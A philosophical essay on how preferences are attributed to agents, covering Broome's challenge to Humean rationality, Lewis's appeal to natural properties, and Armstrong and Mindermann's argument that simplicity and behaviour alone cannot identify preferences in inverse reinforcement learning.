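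This is a serious challenge to the Humean account of rational choice, but it affects the attribution of preferences less than one might expect, because a person is guided by her own expectations about what is good, and these can be wrong. If Maurice believes that it is bad to look like a coward, he will expect less goodness from home-with-mountaineering than from home-with-Rome. His belief distinguishes the two alternatives, and his ranking is coherent whether or not the belief is true.

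### Counting what the agent cares about

A Humean can also resist step 3 with a third remedy. Moderate Humeans already accept a conditional requirement about means and ends, which applies only to someone who doesn't care about the actions for their own sake. They could add a conditional requirement of indifference: if you care about none of the ways two alternatives differ, you shouldn't prefer one to the other. This forbids a combination of attitudes rather than any single preference. The man in the kitchen violates it if he ranks big apples differently according to what lay beside them, because he says he doesn't care about that. The guest does care, so she satisfies the requirement.

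But caring about a difference has to be more than having the preference. If "Maurice cares whether he turned down mountaineering" only means that he prefers home-with-Rome to home-with-mountaineering, the requirement prohibits only a preference that he doesn't have. Dreier and Philip Pettit suggest different ways to give it more content.

Dreier looks to the person's non-practical preferences. He would ask Maurice to imagine a choice between home-with-Rome and mountaineering. If Maurice prefers home-with-Rome, his defence stands. If he prefers mountaineering, splitting "home" hasn't removed the circularity. According to Dreier, Maurice is also irrational if he never noticed that his choices were circular, or noticed and didn't care how staying at home was related to the alternative he had.

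Requiring only that a distinction matter to the agent seems to be what the moderate Humean needs. This requirement separates the Maurice who fears for his reputation from another man who makes the same choices carelessly, and it doesn't imply that any preference is irrational by itself.

Mamou replies with two counterexamples. The first is Mauricette, the skier who feels homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. She would presumably rather go skiing than stay at home, whatever her other options were, so she fails Dreier's test. Her choices still seem reasonable, so passing the test isn't necessary for being rational. The second is Alanis, who is like Mauricette except that she happens to prefer home-with-Rome to skiing, because she values the relief of not being homesick in Rome more than skiing. She passes the test, but Mamou doesn't think this is sufficient to justify her choices.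 How Rome compares with home explains those choices, while the test only compares home with skiing.

Mauricette's case shows that Dreier's single question is too narrow. The question is about home, but the distinction that makes her preferences consistent is between two ways of going to Rome. Alanis is a less convincing counterexample, because nothing in her story makes her preferences circular, and so a moderate Humean has no grounds to criticize her. The test explains her choices wrongly, but people can be consistent for reasons that a test doesn't detect.

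Mamou considers a repaired test that covers all the non-practical preferences, and objects that it demands too much. Maurice's three destinations each appear on two menus, which makes six labelled alternatives and fifteen pairs. Three of these pairs are the choices he faced, so he would have to consider twelve more. With five destinations, there would be 180 such additional pairs. Mamou finds it implausible that Maurice must do this before he can settle on a description, and also objects that the test moves the burden of proof from the observer to Maurice.

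This is a fair objection to a procedure, though someone can be consistent without having checked. The more serious difficulty is that Maurice may have no preference at all between many of these pairs. Wedgwood points out that each preference takes up some of a person's limited mental resources, so nobody has the infinitely many preferences that the representation theorems require. Decision theorists who accept this often require only that a person's preferences can be extended to a complete and coherent set. But if Maurice has only his three practical preferences, and we describe their objects finely enough, such an extension always exists, so the condition excludes nothing. Dreier's test can therefore find incoherence only in people who have formed enough non-practical preferences for a conflict to arise.

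Pettit (1991) holds that the properties of options motivate people, and that people prefer whole options because of those properties. Mamou explains the view with an example in which John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who hoped to spend the evening with him. John wants to go insofar as it means seeing a film, and doesn't want to go insofar as it means disappointing her. On this view, Maurice's two ways of staying at home differ because one makes him look like a coward, a property he dislikes.

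Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Pettit's approach adds anything to Dreier's. They use Lara Buchak's formulations of the two. Dreier's principle is that outcomes differ just when the agent actually has a preference between them, and Pettit's is that outcomes differ just when they differ in properties that the agent desires or doesn't. Baccelli and Mongin say that a theorist would look for the desired properties anyway, to work out the preferences.

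The two principles give different results, however, when the properties balance. Suppose Maurice would like to go to Rome for the ruins and to Lyon for the food, and is indifferent between them. Rome and Lyon are then two alternatives under the principle taken from Pettit but only one under the principle taken from Dreier, which is absurd if we want to say that he is indifferent between two cities. Knowing the properties also lets us infer more about what he would do in other situations. If Maurice hates to look like a coward, for example, he should be reluctant to turn down a parachute jump in favour of an afternoon in the garden.

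Pettit concludes that decision theory depends on our everyday understanding of people to determine which outcomes are the same. Mamou thinks Pettit doesn't do enough to support this. Another problem is that "chosen from the menu of home and Rome" is also a property. Dietrich and List showed that if properties can be this specific, a theory based on them fits any pattern of choices. To exclude any pattern of choices, Pettit's proposal needs some way to establish which properties move Maurice.

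### Decision theory and the agent's own description

Mamou's own answer to Broome is that decision theory does not determine which description is right. He argues that every description of a decision comes with an implicit claim that it includes everything relevant that the agent cares about. For example, a textbook may describe a bet on the colour of a ball entirely in terms of money. This implies that the bettor doesn't also enjoy the sight of a red ball. If she does, the textbook's advice may be wrong for her because the description is incomplete.

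Maurice can't claim that both of his descriptions are complete. If "home", "Rome" and "mountaineering" cover everything he cares about, his preferences are circular and therefore irrational under decision theory. If he needs the four-item description, his preferences aren't circular. The theory applies to preferences under whichever description is used. Mamou concludes that Broome makes a category mistake in claiming that the Humean has to reject both remedies. Moderate Humeanism is a view about preferences under a given description, so it neither includes nor rules out restrictions on descriptions.

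Mamou illustrates the point with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people. Most people choose a programme that will save 200 of them over one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the same programmes are described by the number of deaths, so that the first lets 400 people die, most choose the gamble. Psychologists usually call this inconsistent. He replies that it is inconsistent only if "200 people are saved" and "400 people die" describe the same outcome for the people choosing, which is true if they care only about how many live and die.

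One might hope to avoid choosing a description by using Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. In Jeffrey's theory, people have preferences between propositions, things that can be true or false, and a coarse description and its finer versions have places in the same ranking. If C is the proposition that Maurice looks like a coward, the desirability of staying at home is

Des(home) = Des(home and not C) × P(not C | home) + Des(home and C) × P(C | home).

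Suppose staying home without looking like a coward has a desirability of 10, going to Rome 8, mountaineering 6, and staying home while looking like a coward 2. If Maurice thinks there is a 10% chance that staying home will make him look like a coward, staying home has a desirability of 9 + 0.2 = 9.2 and ranks above Rome. If he thinks the chance is 90%, its desirability is 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 and it ranks below mountaineering.

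Jeffrey's theory requires the coarse and fine descriptions to fit together, but it doesn't determine which of them captures the choice Maurice faced. When someone offers him "home", he may or may not take this to include looking like a coward. Mamou says that a person who always needs an offer spelled out would be odd but not irrational.

This defence protects just a narrow version of moderate Humeanism, on which consistency is the only constraint once somebody has supplied the description. It doesn't answer Broome's question of what should constrain the description. If nothing does, Maurice can always describe his options in a way that makes his preferences consistent. If what he cares about constrains it, the Humean has an answer, but it comes from the appeal to caring, and assigning the problem to a separate theory adds nothing. Mamou largely concedes this. He says that a general argument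 against Humeanism may still succeed at the earlier stage, where the options are described, and that a theory of that stage would probably have to treat caring and relevance as new basic notions, because decision theory can't express them.

More recent replies to Broome also leave the matter open. Of the principles that Buchak lists, Baccelli and Mongin prefer the one based on the agent's actual preferences. They keep Broome's principle as a fallback for when finding out those preferences is impractical or unnecessary. For example, when the woman turns down tea after hearing about the cocaine, her reason for changing her mind is so obvious that no one needs to ask. So they use justification as evidence of what someone prefers, but reject Broome's use of it as a self-sufficient principle.

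Schwarz suggests keeping the simple rule of maximizing expected utility and constraining the utility function instead. For Maurice, one constraint might be that staying home loses the same amount of utility whenever a more daring option is available. The menu would then matter, but only in a fixed way, so some patterns of choice would still be inconsistent with the model. The constraint needn't imply that any preference is irrational, so a Humean could accept it as a hypothesis about Maurice. Baccelli and Mongin think it would be "utterly unpractical" to model regret this way, and Schwarz allows that they may be right for some purposes.

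### The regress worry

All these Humean answers depend on what the agent cares about, which we also have to attribute to her. Suppose an interpreter may split "home" only if Maurice cares about the difference. If the interpreter may attribute any concern to Maurice, he can always add one that makes the choices consistent, so the rule excludes nothing. The interpreter might try to justify that concern by citing a deeper one, for example that Maurice cares about looking brave because he wants his father's approval. But the interpreter has to attribute the deeper concern too, so the same problem arises for it.

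How serious the regress is depends on what preferences are. If what Maurice cares about is settled before anyone interprets him, the rule does exclude some descriptions, and the regress only makes it hard to know which. If his preferences are simply whatever the best interpretation attributes to him, we can't use them to limit the interpretation, and something else has to limit it.

Wedgwood describes a view of this second kind, on which a person has a preference if and only if the best interpretation of her behaviour attributes it to her. The best interpretation must agree with her choices, make her preferences satisfy the axioms as far as possible, and give her preferences that are broadly normal for someone in her situation. The demand for coherence favours redescription whenever she seems inconsistent. Only the demand for normal preferences limits this, and normality is not the same as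 objective value. Wedgwood rejects this view for questions about rationality because he thinks it shows, at best, that a person behaves as if she had the preferences, while rationality depends on her actual mental states.

The obvious reply to the regress is that interpreters have evidence beyond choices. Maurice can tell us that he doesn't want to look like a coward. He may flush when a friend asks why he stayed at home, or he may have spent an hour wondering what people would say. Interpreters have no such evidence about the man in the kitchen, who never thought about the other fruit.

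Feelings are especially good evidence about which features matter to someone, but rather poor evidence about how she ranks whole alternatives. As Wedgwood notes, a person may like cream in her coffee and still drink it black on her doctor's orders. We can infer from her liking that the cream matters to her, but not what she will choose. Since the regress worry is about which features matter to someone, it isn't a problem that feelings often conflict and respond to only part of a situation.

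Speech is more direct evidence but less reliable. Baccelli and Mongin separate the question of whether the agent distinguishes the outcomes as the theorist does from the question of whether she ranks them as the theorist does, and an interpreter needs to answer both. A guest may see what politeness requires and ignore it. Dreier's method of asking people works for simple cases like the guest's, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it works for Allais's gambles. Someone may tell us that she avoided the risky gamble because she would have regretted losing. It doesn't follow that she counts "nothing, after giving up a sure million" as a separate outcome, because regret could have affected her preferences in other ways. She may not understand the question. People may also be mistaken about what they care about, and an interpreter has to work out what their words mean along with what they believe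 and want.

Deliberation can show that a feature mattered to someone before she chose, and wasn't just an excuse she gave afterwards. If Maurice deliberates by asking what would be best, his thinking reveals a judgement about value. Value is then part of the evidence, but only as Maurice sees it. For example, a man who spends the night worrying about a worthless reputation gives us excellent evidence that he cares about it.

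We can also test the attributed concern against new cases. If Maurice is worried about his reputation, he should be happier to stay at home when nobody will learn that he could have gone mountaineering. If he dislikes being a coward as well as looking like one, secrecy should make little difference. We can't derive either prediction from a bare menu label. So evidence beyond the original choices can stop the interpreter from inventing concerns at will, without anyone deciding whether reputation is worth having.

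Evidence of what matters to an agent can't rule out every rival attribution, though. If Maurice has never thought about next June, then "Maurice doesn't want to look like a coward" and "Maurice doesn't want to look like a coward before next June" both fit everything he has said, felt and done so far. Nearly everyone would attribute the simpler concern to him, and nothing in his speech, feelings or deliberation explains why they are right to do so.

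## Do natural properties settle which distinctions count?

According to Lewis, we are right to say that Maurice doesn't want to look like a coward, and wrong to add "before next June", because the extra clause makes the content of his desire less natural. A *natural* property marks a real likeness between the things that have it, which most properties don't. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains, Lewis holds that there is a property for every set of actual and possible objects, however miscellaneous, namely the property of belonging to that set. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* notes that Lewis would count negative charge as far more natural than the property of either being negatively charged or belonging to a spoon.

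The most famous unnatural property is Nelson Goodman's *grue*. *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2007) uses a version in which something is grue if it is green before a certain time and blue after it. If that time is still to come, every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the first implies that emeralds will be green after that time and the second implies that they will be blue.

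Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, proposed that a correct interpretation is biased towards natural contents. On this view, we should take people to believe that emeralds are green rather than grue. We should also take them to want a long life, rather than to want a long life unless they were born on a Monday and, in that case, a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

### Wanting to be warm until 2040

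Ruth turns up the heating in winter, buys thick jumpers and sits near the fire. The obvious explanation is that she wants to be warm. But an interpreter could instead say that she wants to be warm until the end of 2039 and cold from then on. Both attributions fit all her behaviour so far, because it all took place before 2040, when either desire would lead her to act the same way.

Her plans may count against the stranger desire. If she buys a boiler with a guarantee until 2045, she seems to expect to want heat in 2041. But the interpreter can reply that she believes the boiler will break down in 2040, or he can move the date beyond anything she has planned for.

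Fit also covers what Ruth would do, and she would presumably still turn on the heating in 2041. According to Schwarz's *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints*, such facts leave much less room for strange interpretations than Lewis supposed. In Lewis's theory, the content of a mental state also depends on how other actual and possible people in the same state behave, and some of them would surely behave differently if they took grass to be grue.

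But the interpreter can say that Ruth's desires would have changed by 2041. Or Ruth may have no disposition that settles the matter. Lewis discusses the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of *quaddition*, which gives the same results as addition for small numbers but gives 5 if either number is above some limit. A student who has only worked with small numbers may not be disposed to add large ones, because he would put his homework away and complain that it was too hard.

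Lewis also has a general argument that fit is not enough, based on facts that a person never learns. Suppose Ruth pays the heating bill for her mother, who lives far away, and will never find out whether the house is warm. Here are two interpretations of Ruth:

| Interpretation | Chance of a warm house if she pays | Chance of a warm house if she doesn't | Value of a warm house | Value of a cold house |
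|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 90% | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Cruel | 10% | 80% | 0 | 10 |

On the kind interpretation, paying has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and not paying has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2. On the cruel one, Ruth wants a cold house and thinks that paying will probably produce it, so the expected values are again 9 and 2. Both interpretations explain why she pays. Lewis calls two possible worlds equivalent if the person has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. The interpreter can swap the probabilities and values of equivalent worlds without changing the expected value of anything the person might do, and such a swap turns the kind interpretation into the cruel one.

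Requiring natural desires can't exclude the cruel interpretation, because wanting a cold house is no less natural than wanting a warm one. But under that interpretation, Ruth has the odd belief that heating cools the houses she can't see, even though it warms all the houses she can. If we correct that belief and leave her cruel, paying is worth 1 and not paying is worth 8, so she wouldn't pay. Sensible limits on her beliefs are therefore enough to show that she is kind. They don't exclude the desire to be warm until 2040, because an interpreter can combine it with ordinary beliefs, so excluding that desire requires a separate limit.

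### Measuring naturalness and weighing it against fit

Lewis thought physics was our best guide to the *perfectly natural* properties, such as charge and mass. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions in terms of these. By this measure, being a cat is far from perfectly natural, but belonging to a random collection of cats, pencils and puddles is much further.

In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams (2011) offers a toy version of the measure, which counts the connectives ("and", "or", "not") in a property's shortest definition. If positive charge and a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, the property of having both gets a score of 1. A higher score means that a property is less natural.

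If "warm", "cold" and "before 2040" named perfectly natural properties, being warm would score 0. The content of the stranger desire, "warm and before 2040, or cold and not before 2040", would score 4. Both desires fit Ruth's behaviour so far, so we should say that she has the lower-scoring one, the desire to be warm.

This result depends on the vocabulary. A language could have the basic words "wold", for warm before 2040 and cold afterwards, and "carm", for cold before 2040 and warm afterwards. In this language "wold" scores 0, while being warm is "wold and before 2040, or carm and not before 2040", which scores 4. Lewis avoids the problem by requiring definitions to start from perfectly natural properties, whatever words people have. He needs the same rule for laws of nature, which he takes to be the regularities in the theory that best combines simplicity and strength. Without the rule,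 a theorist could make any theory perfectly simple by inventing a predicate that applies to things only in worlds where the theory is true.

Fit can still outweigh naturalness. Lewis says that someone could decide to take up quaddition to tease philosophers, but he would have to go out of his way to do it. To intend to add, he only needs to be in a state that fits both interpretations, because addition is the default. Ruth could likewise want to be warm only until 2040. Suppose we add one point to an attribution's score for every choice it gets wrong. If Ruth starts opening her windows in the snow in January 2040, the ordinary desire gains a point each time. After the fifth time, it has 5 points and the stranger desire has 4, so the stranger one is now the better attribution. The rate of one point per mistake is invented, since Lewis never said how much naturalness should count against fit.

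Lewis holds that for a desire to have a certain content is just for the best interpretation to assign it that content, and that naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation best. He rejects reading this as a psychological claim that people happen to care mostly about natural properties. On his view, nobody could discover that most people had wanted warmth until 2040 all along.

### What Lewis held about desires and words

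Many philosophers have credited Lewis with a theory called *reference magnetism*. Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* describes the usual version, on which a predicate means the most natural property that is more or less consistent with how people use it. This theory is about words and doesn't by itself settle what Ruth wants. Lewis normally reasoned in the other direction, using people's beliefs and desires to explain what their words mean.

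Schwarz (2006) argues in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* that naturalness plays only a small part in Lewis's theory and that Lewis could have dropped it without much damage. Lewis had largely completed his accounts of language and mind before he adopted naturalness in about 1983. He wrote the passages that most suggest the magnetic theory in reply to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that almost any theory comes out true on some interpretation of its words. Lewis accepted Putnam's focus on words for the sake of argument, but said it would be better to start with beliefs and desires. Schwarz concludes in *Against magnetism* that there is no evidence that Lewis ever held the magnetic theory. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride have since claimed to have decisive evidence that he did, but Schwarz finds it unconvincing in *Lewis on magnetism*.

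The dispute matters less for desires, because all sides accept that Lewis applied naturalness to the contents of thought. They disagree about how much it helps determine those contents. Schwarz imagines that Mary orders mushroom soup, and an interpreter says that she wants mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Lewis would exclude this desire as unnatural. Schwarz thinks that more specific principles could exclude it instead, such as that people don't generally believe that soup turns into kangaroos. The interpreter could also say that Mary wants a saucer of mud and believes that ordering soup will get her one. Naturalness doesn't exclude this interpretation, since mud is hardly less natural than soup. Schwarz also doubts that, on our everyday understanding of people, fundamental physics ultimately determines what they want.

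Elliott reads Lewis as setting three separate limits: on basic desires, on which hypotheses people find plausible before they have evidence, and on what a belief or desire can have as its content. Only the limit on contents involves naturalness, and Elliott doesn't consider it essential to the theory. On this reading, Lewis has different reasons for denying that Mary craves mud and for denying that Ruth wants warmth only until 2040.

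Weatherson gives naturalness more importance but a less direct role. It affects which beliefs are reasonable, and since we should interpret people as reasonable, it also affects what they believe and therefore what their words mean. But this naturalness may not be the kind that physicists discover. Weatherson distinguishes *M-natural* properties, which play the metaphysical role of marking likenesses and appearing in laws, from *E-natural* ones, which we can reasonably generalise about on little evidence. Colours are E-natural but not very M-natural. The property of living in a world where all emeralds are green is hardly more M-natural than that of living in a world where all emeralds are grue, because everything in such a world has it, including the rocks, so sharing it doesn't make things really alike. But it is much more E-natural, because a few green emeralds are good evidence for it.

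This is a plausible account of belief, but it is harder to extend to desire. We can say that Ruth lacks the evidence to believe that emeralds are grue, but basic desires don't rest on evidence, so we can't say the same about wanting warmth until 2040. Someone who extends the account has to say that wanting warmth is more reasonable than wanting warmth until 2040. That might be a claim about what is worth wanting, in which case the limit is no longer free of value. Weatherson allows that E-naturalness might depend on how human beings actually generalise. A similar view of desire would let human psychology set the limit.

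### When naturalness selects the wrong interpretation

In his 2007 objection, Williams grants Lewis a great deal, including that every ordinary property has a finite definition in physical terms. Given these concessions, Lewis has a good reply to interpretations that systematically swap what words refer to. Suppose an interpreter says that "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "the Taj Mahal" to Billy, and adjusts every predicate so that the same sentences remain true. "Runs", for example, now applies to the Taj Mahal if and only if Billy runs. Defining the adjusted "runs" apparently requires defining running first and then adding something, so the swapped interpretation is less natural.

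But Williams points out that an interpreter can build a strange interpretation from scratch, using the logician Leon Henkin's method. Suppose a tiny theory consists of "something is a dog" and "something is not a dog". If we interpret it as being about the numbers 0 and 1, and let "dog" apply only to 0, both sentences are true. We didn't need to define dogs first, and a physical definition of a dog would be enormously long, so nothing guarantees that this interpretation is less natural than the ordinary one. Williams concludes that if the world is complicated enough and our language simple enough, the most natural interpretation may be one on which our words refer to the wrong things.

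Weatherson replies that this is a problem for magnetism but not for Lewis. When O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", Daniels walks to the fridge. We can explain this if Daniels wants beer and now believes that it is in the fridge, but not if O'Leary's sentence was about numbers. The reply is even stronger for desires, since an interpretation of Ruth has to explain why her hand moved towards the apple.

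Still, one part of the objection applies to desires. If what Ruth wants has a very long physical definition, a cruder property with a much shorter definition may match most of her behaviour. Politeness may be such a case.

### Polite, rude, fair and unfair

Holding a door, keeping quiet, taking the small apple and refusing a second helping can all be polite, but it is hard to see what they have in common physically. John McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) contains the best-known argument that evaluative concepts may follow no pattern describable in other terms. McDowell was criticising philosophers who divide such a concept into a neutral description and an attitude, so that to call an act kind is to describe it neutrally and also to approve of it. If they were right, an outsider who neither shared nor understood a community's concerns could learn the description and apply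 it to new cases just as members do. McDowell doubted that this is always possible. Members can extend the concept to new cases because they see its point, while an outsider might see only a miscellaneous list of past applications.

He accepted that two acts can't differ in kindness without differing in some other way, but it doesn't follow that all kind acts have some other feature in common. His argument casts doubt on whether a neutral description exists, but doesn't prove that there isn't one. If he is right, though, the physical definition of politeness is at best a very long list, and politeness may count as less natural than many properties that nobody cares about.

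Suppose Ruth's friends record what she takes at meals for a year. She is polite every time except on 3 March, when she is tired and grabs the largest slice. The lengths below are invented:

| What Ruth wants | Connectives in the physical definition | Choices it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To be polite | 10,000 | 1 |
| To have the smallest piece | 100 | 20 |
| To be polite, except on 3 March | 10,010 | 0 |

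Let *w* be the penalty for one connective, measured in mistakes. Politeness has a lower total penalty than the smallest piece only if 1 + 10,000*w* < 20 + 100*w*, so *w* must be below about 0.002. It has a lower total penalty than politeness with an exception only if 1 + 10,000*w* < 10,010*w*, so *w* must be above 0.1. No value of *w* meets both conditions, so none gives the right answer. Giving naturalness enough weight to exclude the invented exception also excludes politeness.

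Lewis could excuse the slip because, as Elliott notes, Lewis allows that a person's mental states don't always have their usual effects. But then we need a way to tell a slip from a preference, and the physical measure doesn't provide one.

A more promising reply is that physics isn't the only source of natural properties. Coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's database have little in common physically, but economists can state useful generalisations about money. Williams considers a view on which there are perfectly natural properties wherever there are laws, causes and real likenesses, including in geology, biology and ecology. We could add psychology and the social sciences. If "polite" then takes five connectives, "smallest piece" takes one, and the exception still adds ten, any *w* between 0.1 and 4.75 gives the right answer.

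Williams has doubts about this view. Even with the vocabulary of all these sciences, it isn't clear how to define artefacts, or *thick* concepts such as cruelty, which both describe and evaluate. And if beliefs and desires are among the natural properties, Lewis can no longer claim to explain them in more basic terms. This is a serious problem for Lewis, though not for an interpreter who only wants to know what Ruth prefers.

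This reply works less well for fairness than for politeness. A sociologist can describe what people in Ruth's town call fair. But Ruth may think they are wrong, and that it is unfair for daughters to do all the washing up. She wants to do what is fair, not what her neighbours call fair. A psychologist might instead describe what Ruth herself would call fair after thinking about it. This is closer to what she wants, but now her own concerns make the distinction eligible, and the likeness between fair acts no longer plays a part.

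We could also give up definitions and treat it as a basic fact that some properties are more natural than others. Politeness could then be quite natural, however long its physical definition. But Williams shows that we need to compare whole interpretations, and comparing single properties may not be enough for that. Suppose interpretations A, B and C each attribute to Ruth one desire about food, one about company and one about work. From most to least natural, the desires about food rank A, B, C, those about company B, C, A, and those about work C, A, B. Then A ranks above B in two of the three cases, B ranks above C in two, and C ranks above A in two. If we choose by counting cases, our ranking of interpretations is circular, as Maurice's choices were. Measuring the length of definitions avoids this, because we can add the lengths up.

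Williams also considers measuring length from the words of an ordinary language such as English, which would make "polite" and "fair" basic. But the choice of English over French or Mandarin is arbitrary, and it leads to mistakes about people with different concepts. If French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer things than English speakers call "green", an interpreter who uses this measure may wrongly take "vert" to mean green. He might also think a foreign guest is following English manners badly when she is correctly following her own.

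### A value-free limit, but a poor one

The physical version of naturalness does not depend on value. We can work out how long a definition is without asking whether anything is worth caring about, so Lewis's proposal is a real alternative to the view that only value can limit distinctions.

The physical measure excludes both too little and too much. It permits cravings for mud, and it doesn't explain why an interpreter may use the presence of a guest, but not the fact that it is Tuesday, to make Ruth's choices among apples consistent. Tuesday is probably the better distinction by this measure, since defining it takes only the rotation of the Earth and a way of counting in sevens, while defining a guest takes people, homes and invitations. The measure also counts heavily against politeness and fairness, which people do act on.

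Naturalness works best when it only breaks ties. If two attributions fit Ruth equally well and one is the other with an arbitrary date added, we should choose the one without the date, and we can do so without knowing whether warmth is good. Similarly, politeness is more natural than politeness until 2040, however long the physical definition of politeness is. But most disputes about distinctions aren't ties like this. Whether Ruth is being polite or just likes small apples depends on which of two quite different concerns she has, and we can't tell which from the length of their physical definitions.

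## Can simplicity and behaviour alone identify preferences?

Lewis compared the contents of single desires. An interpreter could instead compare whole accounts of Ruth, including how she makes decisions and what mistakes she makes, and accept the shortest one that fits her behaviour. This would apply the most permissive view of which distinctions are eligible.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity and behaviour alone can't identify preferences, even for an interpreter who knows what Ruth would do in every possible situation. Their subject is *inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what people want from how they act. Most of these programs assume that people do what best gets them what they want, apart from some random noise. But people also make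 systematic mistakes, such as underestimating how long a job will take. A program that allows for such mistakes has to use the same behaviour to infer both what people want and how well they pursue it.

### Splitting behaviour into wants and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using two components. A *reward function*, R, gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, which represents how much she wants it. A *planner*, p, turns any reward function into a *policy*, which specifies what she does in each situation. Her policy, π, is p(R). The planner contains all her skill and biases. The interpreter observes only π, and any pair of planner and reward function that produces π is *compatible* with it.

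Suppose Ruth takes cake whenever her canteen offers cake and salad. At least three accounts are compatible with this:

| Account of Ruth | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loves cake and gets what she wants | 1 | −1 | Take the option with the highest reward |
| She wants salad and always defeats her own wish | −1 | 1 | Take the option with the lowest reward |
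| She has no preference and simply takes cake | 0 | 0 | Take cake, whatever the rewards |

According to Armstrong and Mindermann's *no-free-lunch theorem*, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The theorem holds because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. The planner in the last row of the table works this way, so we could replace the zeros in that row with any other numbers and Ruth would still choose the cake. Her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out a planner only if that planner would not produce her behaviour under any reward function.

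More observations can resolve some ambiguities, but they can't show whether Ruth loves cake or wants salad and always defeats her own wish. If she walks past the cake shop on her way to the station, we can find out whether she likes the route or only wants the train by watching what she does when the station moves. Armstrong and Mindermann, however, assume that the interpreter already has her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Suppose Ruth would queue for twenty minutes to get cake. Both accounts fit this, because queueing for cake would also defeat a wish for salad. If Ruth says that she loves cake, that is more behaviour to interpret, and on the self-defeating account she always misreports her wishes.

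### Who needs the right answer?

Someone who only wants to predict Ruth's lunch can use any of the three accounts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends treating people as having beliefs and desires because it helps us predict them. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts this aim with attributing preferences to people so that we can satisfy them. For that purpose, the three accounts differ a great deal.

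Armstrong and Mindermann measure the difference by *regret*, the reward someone loses because another person didn't choose the best policy for her. Suppose a host has to serve Ruth either cake or salad and knows only her policy. If she loves cake, salad gives her a reward of −1 instead of 1, a regret of 2. If she secretly wants salad, cake causes the same regret. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 in both cases, which is the best the host can guarantee. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally in 2017 that, for any policy the host follows, the regret is at least half of the worst possible regret on some reward function.

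*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes the danger that a program mistakes people's irrationalities for their values and then promotes them. If Ruth buys cake only because it is next to the till, for example, a program might conclude that she wants cake and put more of it there. This danger is more realistic than someone serving Ruth salad because of a theorem, which is unlikely.

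### Why the strange accounts are short

The three accounts don't seem equally plausible, and one might expect simplicity to explain why. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses are almost certainly complex, because no program much shorter than the list itself can print them. Ruth's full policy is presumably complex too, since it covers everything she might ever do.

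Their argument compares the sensible account of Ruth, whatever it is, with accounts that anyone can construct from her policy:

1. A program that specifies a compatible planner and reward function needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to produce the policy. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
2. Given the policy, a few short instructions produce a strange pair. One has a planner that always follows the policy and a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another has a reward of 1 for whatever the policy recommends and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
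3. These strange pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits, applying its planner to get the policy takes 20 more, and constructing a strange pair from that policy takes another 30. The strange pair then takes at most 1,000,050 bits. Ruth's behaviour may be very complicated, but both pairs have to include that complexity, so it doesn't count against the strange one.

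The reward function that rewards everything Ruth does works like the menu labels that made any choices consistent. On this account, Ruth never makes a mistake. Reversing both the planner and the rewards gives another short account, on which everything she does is a mistake.

We can reverse the sensible account in the same way. Let −R be the reward function with every sign changed, and let −p be the planner that, given any reward function, does what p would do given its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the reversed pair produces the same behaviour. In the cake example, the reversal adds no length, because "take the lowest" is as short as "take the highest". In general it adds at most a few bits. We therefore can't use simplicity to establish whether Ruth wants the things she seems to want or their opposites.

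All these comparisons depend on the choice of programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, a single symbol could stand for the true account of Ruth. Lewis had the same problem with words such as "wold", and solved it by choosing physics as the basic vocabulary. Armstrong and Mindermann instead require a *reasonable* language, one that can express operations such as reversing a sign or ignoring an input in short programs. They admit that nobody has a settled definition of "reasonable". For any two languages, the difference in program length is limited, because a program in one can include a translator for the other, but the translator can be arbitrarily long. Still, a language that needed a thousand lines to reverse a sign would be a strange choice for measuring simplicity.

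Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. We could penalise slow programs, but a planner that just follows Ruth's policy runs about as fast as the policy itself. We could limit the complexity of the reward function alone, but the account on which Ruth wants nothing has the simplest reward function possible. A rule that the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex would exclude that account, but an interpreter could satisfy the rule by using one trick in half of Ruth's situations and another in the rest.

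### Could the sensible account be the shortest?

Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, would still select the sensible account if it were the shortest of all, and a small difference in length could be enough. On the usual way of turning length into probability, each extra bit halves an account's probability before we look at the evidence, so an account that is ten bits shorter than another starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely.

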